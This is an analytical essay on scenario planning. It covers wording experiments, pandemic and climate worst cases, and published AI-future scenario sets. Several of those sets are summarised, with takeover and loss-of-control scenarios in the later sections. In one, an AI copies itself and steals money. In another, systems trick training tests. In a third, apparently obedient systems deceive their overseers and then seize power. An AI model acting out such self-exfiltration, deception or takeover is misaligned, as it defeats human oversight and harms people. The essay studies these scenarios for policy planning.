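In September 2021 they recruited 264 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were native English speakers with a degree or an equivalent qualification. After a short training session, the participants studied diagrams of what drives coronavirus deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. They also saw the August 2021 figures of 2,989 deaths and a median house price of £264,244. Each person then gave a high and a low value for deaths in February 2022 and for house prices in August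 2022. Some were asked for "probable" values, others for "plausible" ones and the rest for "surprising" ones.

Half the diagrams were simple and half were complex, but this made no reliable difference. The table below averages the two kinds.

| Average answer | Probable | Plausible | Surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| High house price | £307,000 | £313,000 | £385,000 |
| Low house price | £232,000 | £222,000 | £191,000 |
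| High number of deaths | 6,600 | 8,900 | 26,900 |
| Low number of deaths | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,800 |

(The article labels these figures as distances from the August values, but they make sense only as the estimates themselves, since subracting the low figures from the high ones gives the ranges it reports.)

The researchers compared how far apart each person's high and low values were. For house prices, "surprising" ranges were wider than "plausible" ones by 0.66 standard deviations and wider than "probable" ones by 0.85, which are fairly large effects. For deaths, the differences were only 0.29 and 0.33. "Plausible" ranges were slightly wider than "probable" ones for house prices, by 0.27 standard deviations, but the difference of 0.19 for deaths could easily be due to chance.

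According to the article's summary, probable and plausible values did not differ significantly, but the results do show a significant difference for house prices. The tests appear to be one-sided, meaning that they tested only for differences in the direction the researchers had predicted. Under the stricter two-sided standard, that difference would no longer be significant, and neither would the difference in deaths between "surprising" and "plausible". The clearest finding is therefore that "surprising" widened the ranges for house prices.

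The figure of 26,900 deaths is much less reliable. Among people who saw the simple diagram and the word "surprising", the average high estimate was 41,095, with a standard deviation of about 124,000, so a few people must have given very large numbers. Those who saw the complex diagram averaged 12,610.

Afterwards, participants rated how well eleven statements fitted the word they had worked with. In the "plausible" group, statements about being likely formed one cluster, and statements about having a compelling story and coherent causes formed another. People can apparently tell the two ideas apart when they read about them, although they still gave fairly similar numbers.

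### Are more extreme answers better?

The experiment can't show that the more extreme answers were better, because the researchers did not compare them with what happened. Even that comparison would not have settled much, since a house-price range from zero to a billion pounds would always contain the true price but be useless. To judge whether a range is too wide, we need to know how often it is meant to contain the truth, and we can't learn that from any of the three words.

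A wider range can still be more useful. Suppose the renter in Leeds buys a house with a 20 per cent deposit and borrows the rest. The average "probable" low price is 12 per cent below the August figure, and the average "plausible" one is 16 per cent below. If her house lost either amount in its first year, she could still sell it, repay the loan and have money left over. The average "surprising" low price is 28 per cent below the August figure. After a fall of that size she would owe more than the house was worth, and if she also lost her job, selling the house would not clear the loan. Only the "surprising" range includes this danger. She still has to find out how often prices fall that far before deciding what to pay for protection.

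The participants worked alone for about twenty minutes and most were probably not experts on epidemics or housing, so a group of specialists might respond differently. But a ministry could easily try the new wording by asking for surprising values when it collects ideas, then asking separately how likely they are.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

Requiring every scenario to be plausible is particularly risky for catastrophic scenarios, because it can exclude unlikely events that are worth preparing for. Suppose losing the grid for years would cost the country 1,000 units, where a unit is any fixed sum of money, and keeping manual controls and trained crews would prevent the loss for 1 unit. If the chance of losing the grid without this precaution is 0.2 per cent, the expected loss is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 units, twice the cost of the precaution.

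Few panels would call a future with a 0.2 per cent chance plausible, especially if they treat "plausible" much like "probable". They would drop the scenario without asking about the crews. Dropping such unlikely scenarios does little harm when the losses are small. If the worst outcome cost 10 units, a 0.2 per cent chance of it would justify spending only 0.02 units, and the panel could safely ignore it.

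The precaution breaks even when the chance of the disaster, multiplied by the share of disasters the crews would prevent, equals 0.1 per cent. If the crews would succeed only one time in four, a 0.2 per cent chance no longer justifies them, and a 0.05 per cent chance does not justify them even if they always succeed. Hardly anyone can tell 0.2 per cent from 0.05 per cent by instinct, so the panel needs evidence, such as how often grids have failed elsewhere and how long they took to restart.

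A loss that people can't undo may also deserve more weight than it gets in this sum. A country can recover from 1,000 separate losses of 1 unit spread over a century, but perhaps not from losing all 1,000 units in one winter.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government plans for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible form a risk could take after officials have set aside highly unlikely variations. This is a compromise between planning for the expected future and planning for every possible one. It gives hospitals and local councils something definite to prepare for, but it also makes their preparations depend on what officials find plausible.

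The UK government's public risk register of 2017 shows how much can depend on which futures are judged plausible. It described an influenza pandemic that could make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. A separate entry on emerging infectious diseases mentioned several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19, an emerging infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

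Officials had described mass death from a respiratory virus in the influenza entry, but under new diseases they had listed only a small outbreak. This fitted recent experience, because the SARS outbreak of 2003 had barely touched Britain. The plausible worst case based on that experience was hundreds or thousands of times too small.

The public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended relying less on single reasonable worst cases and assessing a wider range of scenarios. This seems right, because planning for one worst case for each named disease can miss diseases that behave differently. A government could instead use morphological analysis to vary how a disease spreads, how soon symptoms appear and how many patients die, and then ask which measures help against most combinations.

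Derbyshire argues that Shackle's theory might have helped when the virus arrived. The government first tried to model the virus's spread, using early figures that underestimated its growth. He cites an estimate that a strict quarantine one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives, and suggests that attention to extreme outcomes might have led the government to impose one immediately.

That is easier to say in hindsight. A strict quarantine also has alarming worst cases, including lost schooling and a deep recession, which officials would have had to weigh against deaths. Derbyshire acknowledges that Shackle never explained how to compare outcomes measured in different units, and suggests ranking the objectives and considering them in order. People would still have to agree on the ranking.

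### When anything possible can claim a place

If the panel abandons plausibility altogether, it faces the opposite problem, because logic and physics allow endless futures. If a hundred people each propose a disaster and a precaution costing 1 unit, the ministry will spend 100 units, perhaps mostly on made-up dangers.

Multiplying chances by losses does not solve this, because a writer can make the loss as large as she likes. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10 billion units has an expected loss of 10 units, five times that of the grid failure. If the panel lowers the chance to one in a trillion, she can raise the loss to 10 trillion. Nobody has evidence that would distinguish a one-in-a-billion story from a one-in-a-trillion story, so the result depends on how large a loss she imagines.

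Mere possibilities can also support opposite decisions. Manual controls might save the country from a faulty update, but a saboteur might use them to start the disaster they were meant to prevent. Without some evidence about which is more likely, the ministry has no reason to prefer keeping the controls to removing them.

Derbyshire describes the same dilemma for risk analysts. If they draw the limits of the possible too narrowly, events outside those limits will surprise them, but if they draw them too broadly, policymakers stop trusting the analysis.

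A panel could use any of these tests to decide what to admit.

| Test | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chance exceeds a fixed level, such as 1 per cent. | It is quick and treats every story alike. | It excludes the grid failure at 0.2 per cent, however great the loss. |
| The expected loss exceeds the cost of a precaution. | It admits unlikely disasters that are worth preventing. | A writer can pass it by inflating the loss. |
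| The writer can give a route from the present, with evidence for each step. | The panel can check the steps and dispute them one at a time. | It excludes dangers nobody understands yet, and a detailed route seems likelier than it is. |
| Nobody can name an obstacle that would stop it. | It makes good use of doubters, who know the obstacles best. | It admits a great many stories. |

For catastrophes, the panel should probably ask how the events could happen before estimating their probability. The faulty update scenario passes this first test. One supplier could come to run the grid, the payment system and the hospital pharmacies, since large suppliers already serve many industries. A bad update can also reach many customers at once. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The weakest step in the scenario is that every attempt to restart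 the grid fails, so the engineers should look for evidence on that step. If they find the probability high enough to justify paying for the crews, the scenario belongs in the set.

Suppose someone proposes that an unknown kind of radiation will erase every memory chip on Earth. No one can say where it would come from or why it has never happened before. The panel can leave this story out without claiming that it is impossible, by counting it under "other" with everything else nobody can describe properly.

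Because plausibility depends on the judge, the panel should also consider who applies the test. A majority vote favours what most members already know, so it would be better to admit a catastrophe if even one well-informed person can explain how it could happen and defend that explanation against the others' questions. If the story was implausible, the ministry loses a few hours of reading, but excluding a plausible one could leave the country without trained crews.

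### The climate pathway that people called business as usual

An extreme scenario can also mislead people by seeming more probable than it is. RCP8.5 was the highest of the pathways for future greenhouse gas levels that climate researchers published around 2011. The number means that by 2100 the Earth would absorb about 8.5 watts more per square metre than before industrialisation. Its designers assumed a very large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. They placed it near the top of the range of futures without climate policy.

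Many later studies and news reports nevertheless called it "business as usual", as though it showed where the world was heading. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that reaching such emissions would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. They accepted studying the pathway as an unlikely worst case, but asked researchers to stop presenting it as the expected result of no further climate action.

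Three other scientists, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy, defended the pathway the same year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had stayed within about 1 per cent of the pathway's, and argued that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Their comparison is accurate, but it is weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways in the set had hardly separated by 2020 and emissions that closely matched one also matched the others. The early months of *AI 2027* were weak evidence about its endings for a similar reason.

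The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, said in 2021 that the likelihood of such high emissions was considered low because of recent changes in the energy sector. The scenarios for the newest round of climate models, CMIP7, still include a high-emissions pathway, but its emissions are lower than before. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios, judged that emissions at the old level had become implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions.

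"Become" is the right word because the judgement depends on what people know. The amount of coal in the ground has barely changed since 2011, but the price of the alternatives and government policy have, and these changes altered what a well-informed person could believe about the rest of the century. It may therefore have been reasonable for the original designers to include the pathway and for their successors to remove it.

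Lower emissions don't rule out very high warming, though. The pathway describes what people emit, and the climate's response is a separate uncertainty. Derbyshire and colleagues note that the climate could be far more sensitive to carbon emissions than scientists think. An engineer designing a sea wall can therefore plan for much higher seas even after concluding that the pathway's heavy coal use is implausible.

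## Scenario sets for the long-run future of AI

AI scenarios can separate causes from outcomes, much as climate researchers separate emissions from warming. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) did this in July 2025 in *The future of AI*, the main part of its study *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. It contains five stories about how AI might develop, each with two endings. In one story, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, which leads either to a "cognitive revolution" that frees people from want or to a "loss of control" in which machines rule.

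### From 512 combinations to ten endings

CFG started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It set aside those that mainly cause other factors, such as a global recession, and those that mainly result from other factors, such as job losses. It turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions, including whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, whether anyone knows how to keep very capable systems pursuing their developers' goals, and whether the public can download a very powerful model.

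Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. Like the ministry in its morphological analysis, CFG crossed out inconsistent pairs and triplets of answers, but it also crossed out some that were irrelevant to policy. Applying its four published examples of these exclusions literally would leave 210 combinations. The researchers then grouped what remained into about ten stories, partly to avoid overwhelming readers, so the final set depends more on their judgement than on the arithmetic.

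Some of the eliminations are questionable. CFG ruled out futures without a treaty in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone else but the best American developer is less than a year ahead of its best Chinese rival. These conditions contradict each other only if the leader is American. A Chinese leader could satisfy both, because the best American developer would then be behind. The rule therefore removes futures in which China has a clear lead, and none of the published stories includes such a lead.

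CFG also ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not find AI urgent enough. But governments can race because of what they expect AI to do later. In CFG's own arms-race story, the American president starts a secret programme in 2026 after seeing how well a model can hack, long before AI dramatically speeds up research.

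In a third elimination, CFG left out the possibility that powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is reasonable in a set meant to reveal dangers, but it affects the balance between good and bad futures, so the number of bad endings doesn't indicate how likely a bad ending is.

Twenty outside experts, none directly from the AI industry, commented on the drafts. CFG had assumed an arms race would end in fighting, but some of the feedback suggested it could settle into a long stand-off, so CFG wrote both endings. It considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it.

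CFG added some numbers, though they don't always match the stories. It put the largest training run of 2024 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and assumed that this would grow by at most 3.5 times a year in the take-off story. At that rate, the largest run in 2028 would use about 6.9 × 10²⁸ operations, but in the story the leading models have passed 10²⁹ by that summer. The story's figure may combine several rounds of training, which would explain part of the gap.

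### What decides each ending

Each of the five stories reaches a point where it can go either way.

| Story | What drives it | What decides the ending | Better ending | Worse ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs short, and AI systems learn to trick the tests used to train them. | Whether one last, enormous training run works | *A bright winter*: it fails, investors leave, and cheap AI becomes an ordinary tool. | *Decentralised mayhem*: it works, others copy it, and criminals use a downloadable version. |
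| Big AI | A few American companies dominate useful AI agents. | Whether Europe has a competitive supplier of its own | *The agent economy*: customers can switch, and growth rises modestly. | *Silicon blackmail*: the companies withdraw from Europe in a dispute over regulation. |
| Diplomacy | An AI system copies itself and steals about $140,000, which frightens governments into cooperating. | Whether researchers learn to detect deception by AI | *Licensed utopia*: a treaty allows a few inspected companies to continue. | *Unstable pause*: safety research lags, and rivalry wears the agreement down. |
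| Arms race | The United States and China treat AI as a decisive weapon. | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it | *Multipolar world*: a nuclear stand-off ends in an uneasy truce. | *Hot war*: automated forces fight, and each side bombs the other's data centres. |
| Take-off | AI systems automate AI research. | Whether the systems are as obedient as they seem | *The cognitive revolution*: machines provide abundance and largely run society. | *Loss of control*: they seize power and build a successor with goals of its own. |

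This arrangement addresses much of Pierre Wack's complaint that labels such as "best case" hide causes. In the plateau story, an engineering failure leads to the pleasant ending, while a success leads to the unpleasant one. A team told to write an optimistic scenario would probably have started by assuming that the training run succeeds.

Pairing the endings also helps a reader see where a policy could make a difference. In the Big AI story, Europe's bargaining position depends on having another supplier, which European governments could start paying for now. Both diplomacy endings begin with a ban on releasing the most capable models, but in the worse one the ban also stops outside scientists from studying the systems they are trying to make safe. A government could draft an exception for trusted scientists before it needs the ban.

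But the mood can return after the story splits. In *A bright winter*, large organisations defend themselves well against hackers, new international rules make it harder to obtain dangerous biological materials, and most analysts regard AI's heavy use of electricity as a temporary problem. The failed training run doesn't explain all of this good luck. Having exactly two endings may also suggest that the two are equally likely, though CFG never says so. And the better ending of the arms race is good only compared with the other, a war between nuclear powers, since markets crash and cyberattacks continue.

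### Other sets and their questions

The physicist Max Tegmark looked much further ahead in his book *Life 3.0*, which has a chapter on the next 10,000 years. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the chapter's twelve outcomes. In one, property rights keep the peace between humans and superintelligent machines. In another, humans live alongside cyborgs and minds copied into computers, with a guaranteed income and no private property. In others, a machine rules people kindly, keeps them like zoo animals or gets rid of them. In three, nobody ever builds superintelligence, because of a surveillance state, a return to a simpler life or human extinction by other means. The scenarios mostly describe end states, with little about how the world would reach them.

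Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed using scenarios to choose strategies against existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It argued that forecasts alone could not guide AI policy. In one tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters debated the risk for months without moving closer to agreement. Under Convergence Analysis's proposal, researchers vary the driving forces to produce scenarios, then judge each strategy by whether it blocks the known paths to catastrophe or supports a "theory of victory", a path that avoids catastrophe.

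Convergence Analysis warned against judging driving forces one at a time. Hua and Belfield studied whether European competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. Their factors could be combined in 486 ways, and they considered most of the factors separately. But whether one factor is good or bad can depend on another. The early arrival of human-level AI might be welcome if making it safe is easy and alarming if it is hard, so speed alone does not make a scenario good or bad.

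Convergence Analysis also described a set from Anthropic that does use attitude labels. Anthropic distinguishes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios by how hard it is to make AI safe, and wants its research to be useful in all three. In the pessimistic scenario, attempts to make AI safe fail, but research on measuring safety could convince others that the problem is insoluble. If they then stopped building dangerous systems, the outcome could be tolerable. The labels describe a cause of the outcome, so they avoid Wack's objection as long as nobody mistakes them for descriptions of the outcome itself.

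The Canadian exercise was closer to government. In March 2025 about thirty people, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, met in Ottawa to consider national security in 2030. A think tank and the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian prime minister, held the workshop together. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, which makes 30 futures, and selected five:

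- AI stalls at about its present level.
- AI advances quickly but stops just short of human ability, on a "precarious precipice".
- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence.
- A single company or government controls the only one.
- Nobody controls it.

They chose mostly extreme futures because governments neglect them. They think it very unlikely that people could control a superintelligence built by 2030, but included two scenarios where this happens because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. This is a good reason to include a scenario they find hard to believe, because when powerful people act on a belief, others need to know what would follow even if it were true.

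The 2026 report divides policies into "no regrets" actions, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which prevent the worst outcome in one scenario. It recommends starting both as soon as possible, since a government that waits may run out of time. But some of the bets conflict. The bet for a stall is to remove rules that slow the adoption of AI, while one of the bets for the precipice is to agree international limits on adoption. A government can prepare for both but can't fully carry them both out, so it still has to compare them, perhaps by regret, as the labour ministry did.

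The UK Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030. According to CFG, it used morphological analysis to build them. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a very capable system spreads through the economy before anyone can test it fully. The other three are about unpredictable advanced systems, disruption to jobs and a "Wild West" of misuse.

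To find subjects for the scenarios in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Costa and Aparicio (2025) searched a database of academic papers and used a program to sort the papers' vocabulary into six topics. They judged three of these to be both important and highly uncertain: AI in education, renewable energy, and financial technology. They used these three topics to write four scenarios, an "optimistic future", a "technological stagnation", a "sustainability focus" and an "economic downturn".

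The method can cover a large literature with little effort, but it finds the topics researchers write about, which may not be the ones that matter most. One of the six topics was mainly about genes, proteins and cancer, and none of the three selected for the scenarios was about whether people can control AI. The four scenario titles also don't describe mutually exclusive futures, since a country could easily have stagnation and a downturn at once.

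Costa and Aparicio then added equations in which an index of economic growth follows an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling. The ceiling equals a starting value plus contributions from AI in education and from renewable energy. If the starting value is 1 and each contributes up to 0.5, the ceiling is 2 when both are at their highest level and 1.5 when both are at half that level. As long as the contributions are positive, more AI can never harm the economy in the model, so the model can't represent most of the dangers in the other sets.

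| Set | Question | Horizon | Scenarios | Method | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | How might advanced AI develop? | 2028 to 2032, with one epilogue to 2196 | 5, with 10 endings | Nine yes-or-no factors, then expert comments | Testing policies |
| Tegmark | How might people live after superintelligence, or without it? | The next 10,000 years | 12 | A list of end states | Public debate |
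| Convergence Analysis | Which strategies reduce existential risk? | Not fixed | None of its own | Varying the driving forces | Choosing strategies and questions to forecast |
| Canadian workshop | What could AI mean for national security? | 2030 | 5 | Three factors with 30 combinations | Preparing governments |
| UK government | What might advanced AI bring? | 2030 | 5 | Morphological analysis | Informing policy |
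| Costa and Aparicio | How will AI shape society and the economy? | "The coming years" | 4 | Topic modelling and a ranking by impact and uncertainty | Advising governments and companies |

In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published a paper on possible AI trajectories through 2030. The groups producing these scenarios are not independent of one another. Cass-Beggs and da Mota both gave CFG feedback on its scenarios, as did people from Convergence Analysis, two of the OECD paper's authors and two of *AI 2027*'s. A danger may therefore appear in several sets partly because the same few dozen people discussed it.

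### Common, rare and missing futures

The table sorts the 36 scenarios and endings by the four framings. The last column lists those that could be good or bad depending on the reader's values or who is in charge.

| Set | Optimistic | Pragmatic | Pessimistic | Catastrophic | Depends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | A bright winter; Licensed utopia | The agent economy | Decentralised mayhem; Silicon blackmail; Unstable pause; Multipolar world | Hot war; Loss of control | The cognitive revolution |
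| Tegmark | Libertarian utopia; Egalitarian utopia; Benevolent dictator; Protector god | None | Reversion | Conquerors; Zookeeper; 1984; Self-destruction | Gatekeeper; Enslaved god; Descendants |
| Canadian workshop | None | AI stall; Precarious precipice | Rival superintelligences | Uncontrolled superintelligence | Single controlled superintelligence |
| UK government | None | AI disappoints | Unpredictable advanced AI; AI disrupts the workforce; AI Wild West | None | Advanced AI on a knife edge |
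| Costa and Aparicio | Optimistic future; Sustainability focus | None | Technological stagnation; Economic downturn | None | None |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

Another reader would classify several of these scenarios differently. Someone who values self-government above comfort would call the benevolent dictator catastrophic, and *Hot war* ends before we learn whether anyone uses nuclear weapons. Still, a few changes would not alter the general pattern. Half of the futures are pessimistic or catastrophic, and the two government exercises contain no optimistic one. This is partly because security officials use such exercises to prepare for threats. But Convergence Analysis found a similar imbalance in research on existential risk, where far more published work describes threats than theories of victory. A government that has studied only bad futures may not know what to build.

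Tegmark's list has only one pessimistic outcome because a pessimistic scenario leaves recovery possible, and over thousands of years most bad outcomes either end or become permanent.

The catastrophes in these sets come from superintelligence, a war between great powers, a permanent surveillance state, or disasters that AI did not cause. None resembles the labour ministry's faulty software update, although Cass-Beggs and da Mota do mention local disasters from unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. A planner who relied on the published sets might prepare for rogue AI but neglect practical precautions such as backup transformers.

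### Slow progress in the pragmatic place

Only four of the 36 futures are pragmatic, and AI advances slowly or moderately in three of them. In the fourth, the precipice, AI advances rapidly, but progress pauses before AI matches humans at everything. Some companies waste fortunes on the wrong systems, but most people still become richer.

These scenarios seem to rest on the assumption that ordinary institutions can cope with slow AI, and that fast AI turns out either very well or disastrously. That may be right. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect human-level AI to lead almost at once to superintelligence, which would leave institutions little time to muddle through. But a pragmatic scenario describes how people behave, so it should be possible to write one for any speed of progress. *Licensed utopia* comes closest to a pragmatic scenario with fast AI, with its slow paperwork, blackmailed researchers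 and hurried security rules, though it ends too well to be pragmatic.

One way to fill the gap would be a story in which AI improves very quickly in laboratories while the rest of the economy adopts it slowly. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a serious possibility. Regulators, liability rules and old working habits can delay adoption, and factories had electricity for decades before it measurably raised productivity. Others reply that very capable systems could remove these obstacles by learning how each organisation works and solving its problems. A scenario that followed one hospital through ten years of such AI would be worth writing because its writer would have to take a position on this dispute.

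Slow progress has also become a poor choice for the future that most people should expect. In CFG's plateau story, finished in April 2025, companies find it harder to raise money for huge data centres by late 2025, and progress has levelled off by late 2026. But investors valued the leading AI company at $500 billion in October 2025, and the AI Futures Project's August 2026 comparison with *AI 2027* and METR's later estimate for Anthropic both pointed to rapid progress. Progress did not level off on the story's schedule, and it may have accelerated.

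Parts of the plateau story came true, such as coding agents becoming routine. But programmers depend on such agents in the other stories too, so their routine use is not evidence for a plateau.

A plateau could still come later. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers will use up the available high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, and nobody yet knows how well artificial data can replace it. The 2026 measurements are stronger evidence against CFG's dates than against its mechanism. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call almost no progress by 2030 "highly unrealistic", but keep that scenario as a lower limit and point out that the economy would still change greatly as people learned to use existing systems. A ministry could also include a plateau as a lower limit, provided that it doesn't call it the realistic scenario.

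### What a long horizon changes

Most of these sets are about the long-run consequences of AI but stop by 2032, because their authors think the decisive events could happen within a few years. Only Tegmark's outcomes and the epilogue to *Loss of control* extend past 2050, the labour ministry's date. The further a scenario extends into the future, the less its readers can rely on what short scenarios take for granted.

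A robust option needs somebody to carry it out. In *Licensed utopia*, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites today, enforces an AI treaty in 2032. In one version of the Canadian scenario about rival superintelligences, AI companies may effectively control governments and their armies. A policy that depends on honest inspectors would fail there, however well written. Anyone testing a policy over a long period should therefore ask which institution must survive for the policy to work, and what would happen if a rival captured that institution.

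The institution also has to keep improving. Convergence Analysis points out that a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. If the chance started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total would stay below 2 per cent however long people waited. A treaty that holds the yearly risk steady at a low level may therefore look like a success in 2032 and still be inadequate over the following century.

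People also disagree more about what counts as good. In Tegmark's "Descendants", machines replace humanity gracefully, and the last humans regard them as worthy children. Most people would call this catastrophic because humans go extinct, but someone who thinks conscious machines could live lives as valuable as ours might call it a happy ending. Cass-Beggs and da Mota leave open whether a superintelligence could have experiences, and note that if an uncontrolled one had none, its spread through space could be worthless. Whether the same events are framed as good or catastrophic therefore depends on an unsolved problem about consciousness.

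In the epilogue to *Loss of control*, the 220 million humans remaining by 2196 have perfect health and every comfort, but live in reserves they may never leave. CFG presents this life as numbing and empty. People who grew up there might disagree, and it isn't obvious whether their opinion should count for more than ours. Any focal question should specify whose gains and losses matter, but this is much harder when many of the people concerned don't exist yet and the scenario will shape what they want.

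Signposts also become less useful, because the early years of a long scenario fit many endings. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Either event would be good evidence of rapid progress, but wouldn't show whether a take-off was heading for abundance or loss of control. In CFG's story, the systems seem helpful and obedient for years before both endings. The leading company has a kind of lie detector for AI, but its standard of honesty is based on older models, which may have been deceptive too. Nobody in the story has a test that a deceptive system couldn't pass, which a signpost for the ending would require.

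Finally, publishing a scenario may change what happens. If *Loss of control* persuades governments to prevent a disaster, later readers may think it was wrong. An arms-race scenario could instead help cause the race it describes. In CFG's version, China accelerates its programme when it discovers the American one. Officials who read this might conclude that their rival has already started and begin a programme of their own. Sarma and colleagues list this kind of influence among the limitations of AI forecasting. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened if the scenario had not been published. Authors can at least reduce the danger by describing how a race might stop as carefully as how it starts.

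### Whether anyone decided differently

No government or company is clearly known to have changed a decision because of any of these scenario sets. This is only weak evidence that they had no effect, because officials rarely record what changed their minds and most of the sets are recent. The Canadian workshop probably had the best chance of influencing policy, since a central government office helped to run it and intelligence officials took part. But it followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, so outsiders would struggle to trace its effects.

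Of these sets, Anthropic's three scenarios are the most closely tied to an actual choice, because the company uses them to explain what research it does. But we can't tell whether the scenarios led to the research programme or justified one the company already wanted. CFG can show that expert comments and new Chinese models changed its scenarios. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that the scenarios changed a policy.

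Organisers could find out more at little cost by asking each official, before the next workshop, to write down which policies she would fund and how much she would spend on each. They could ask again a year later, and put the same questions to similar officials who had not attended.
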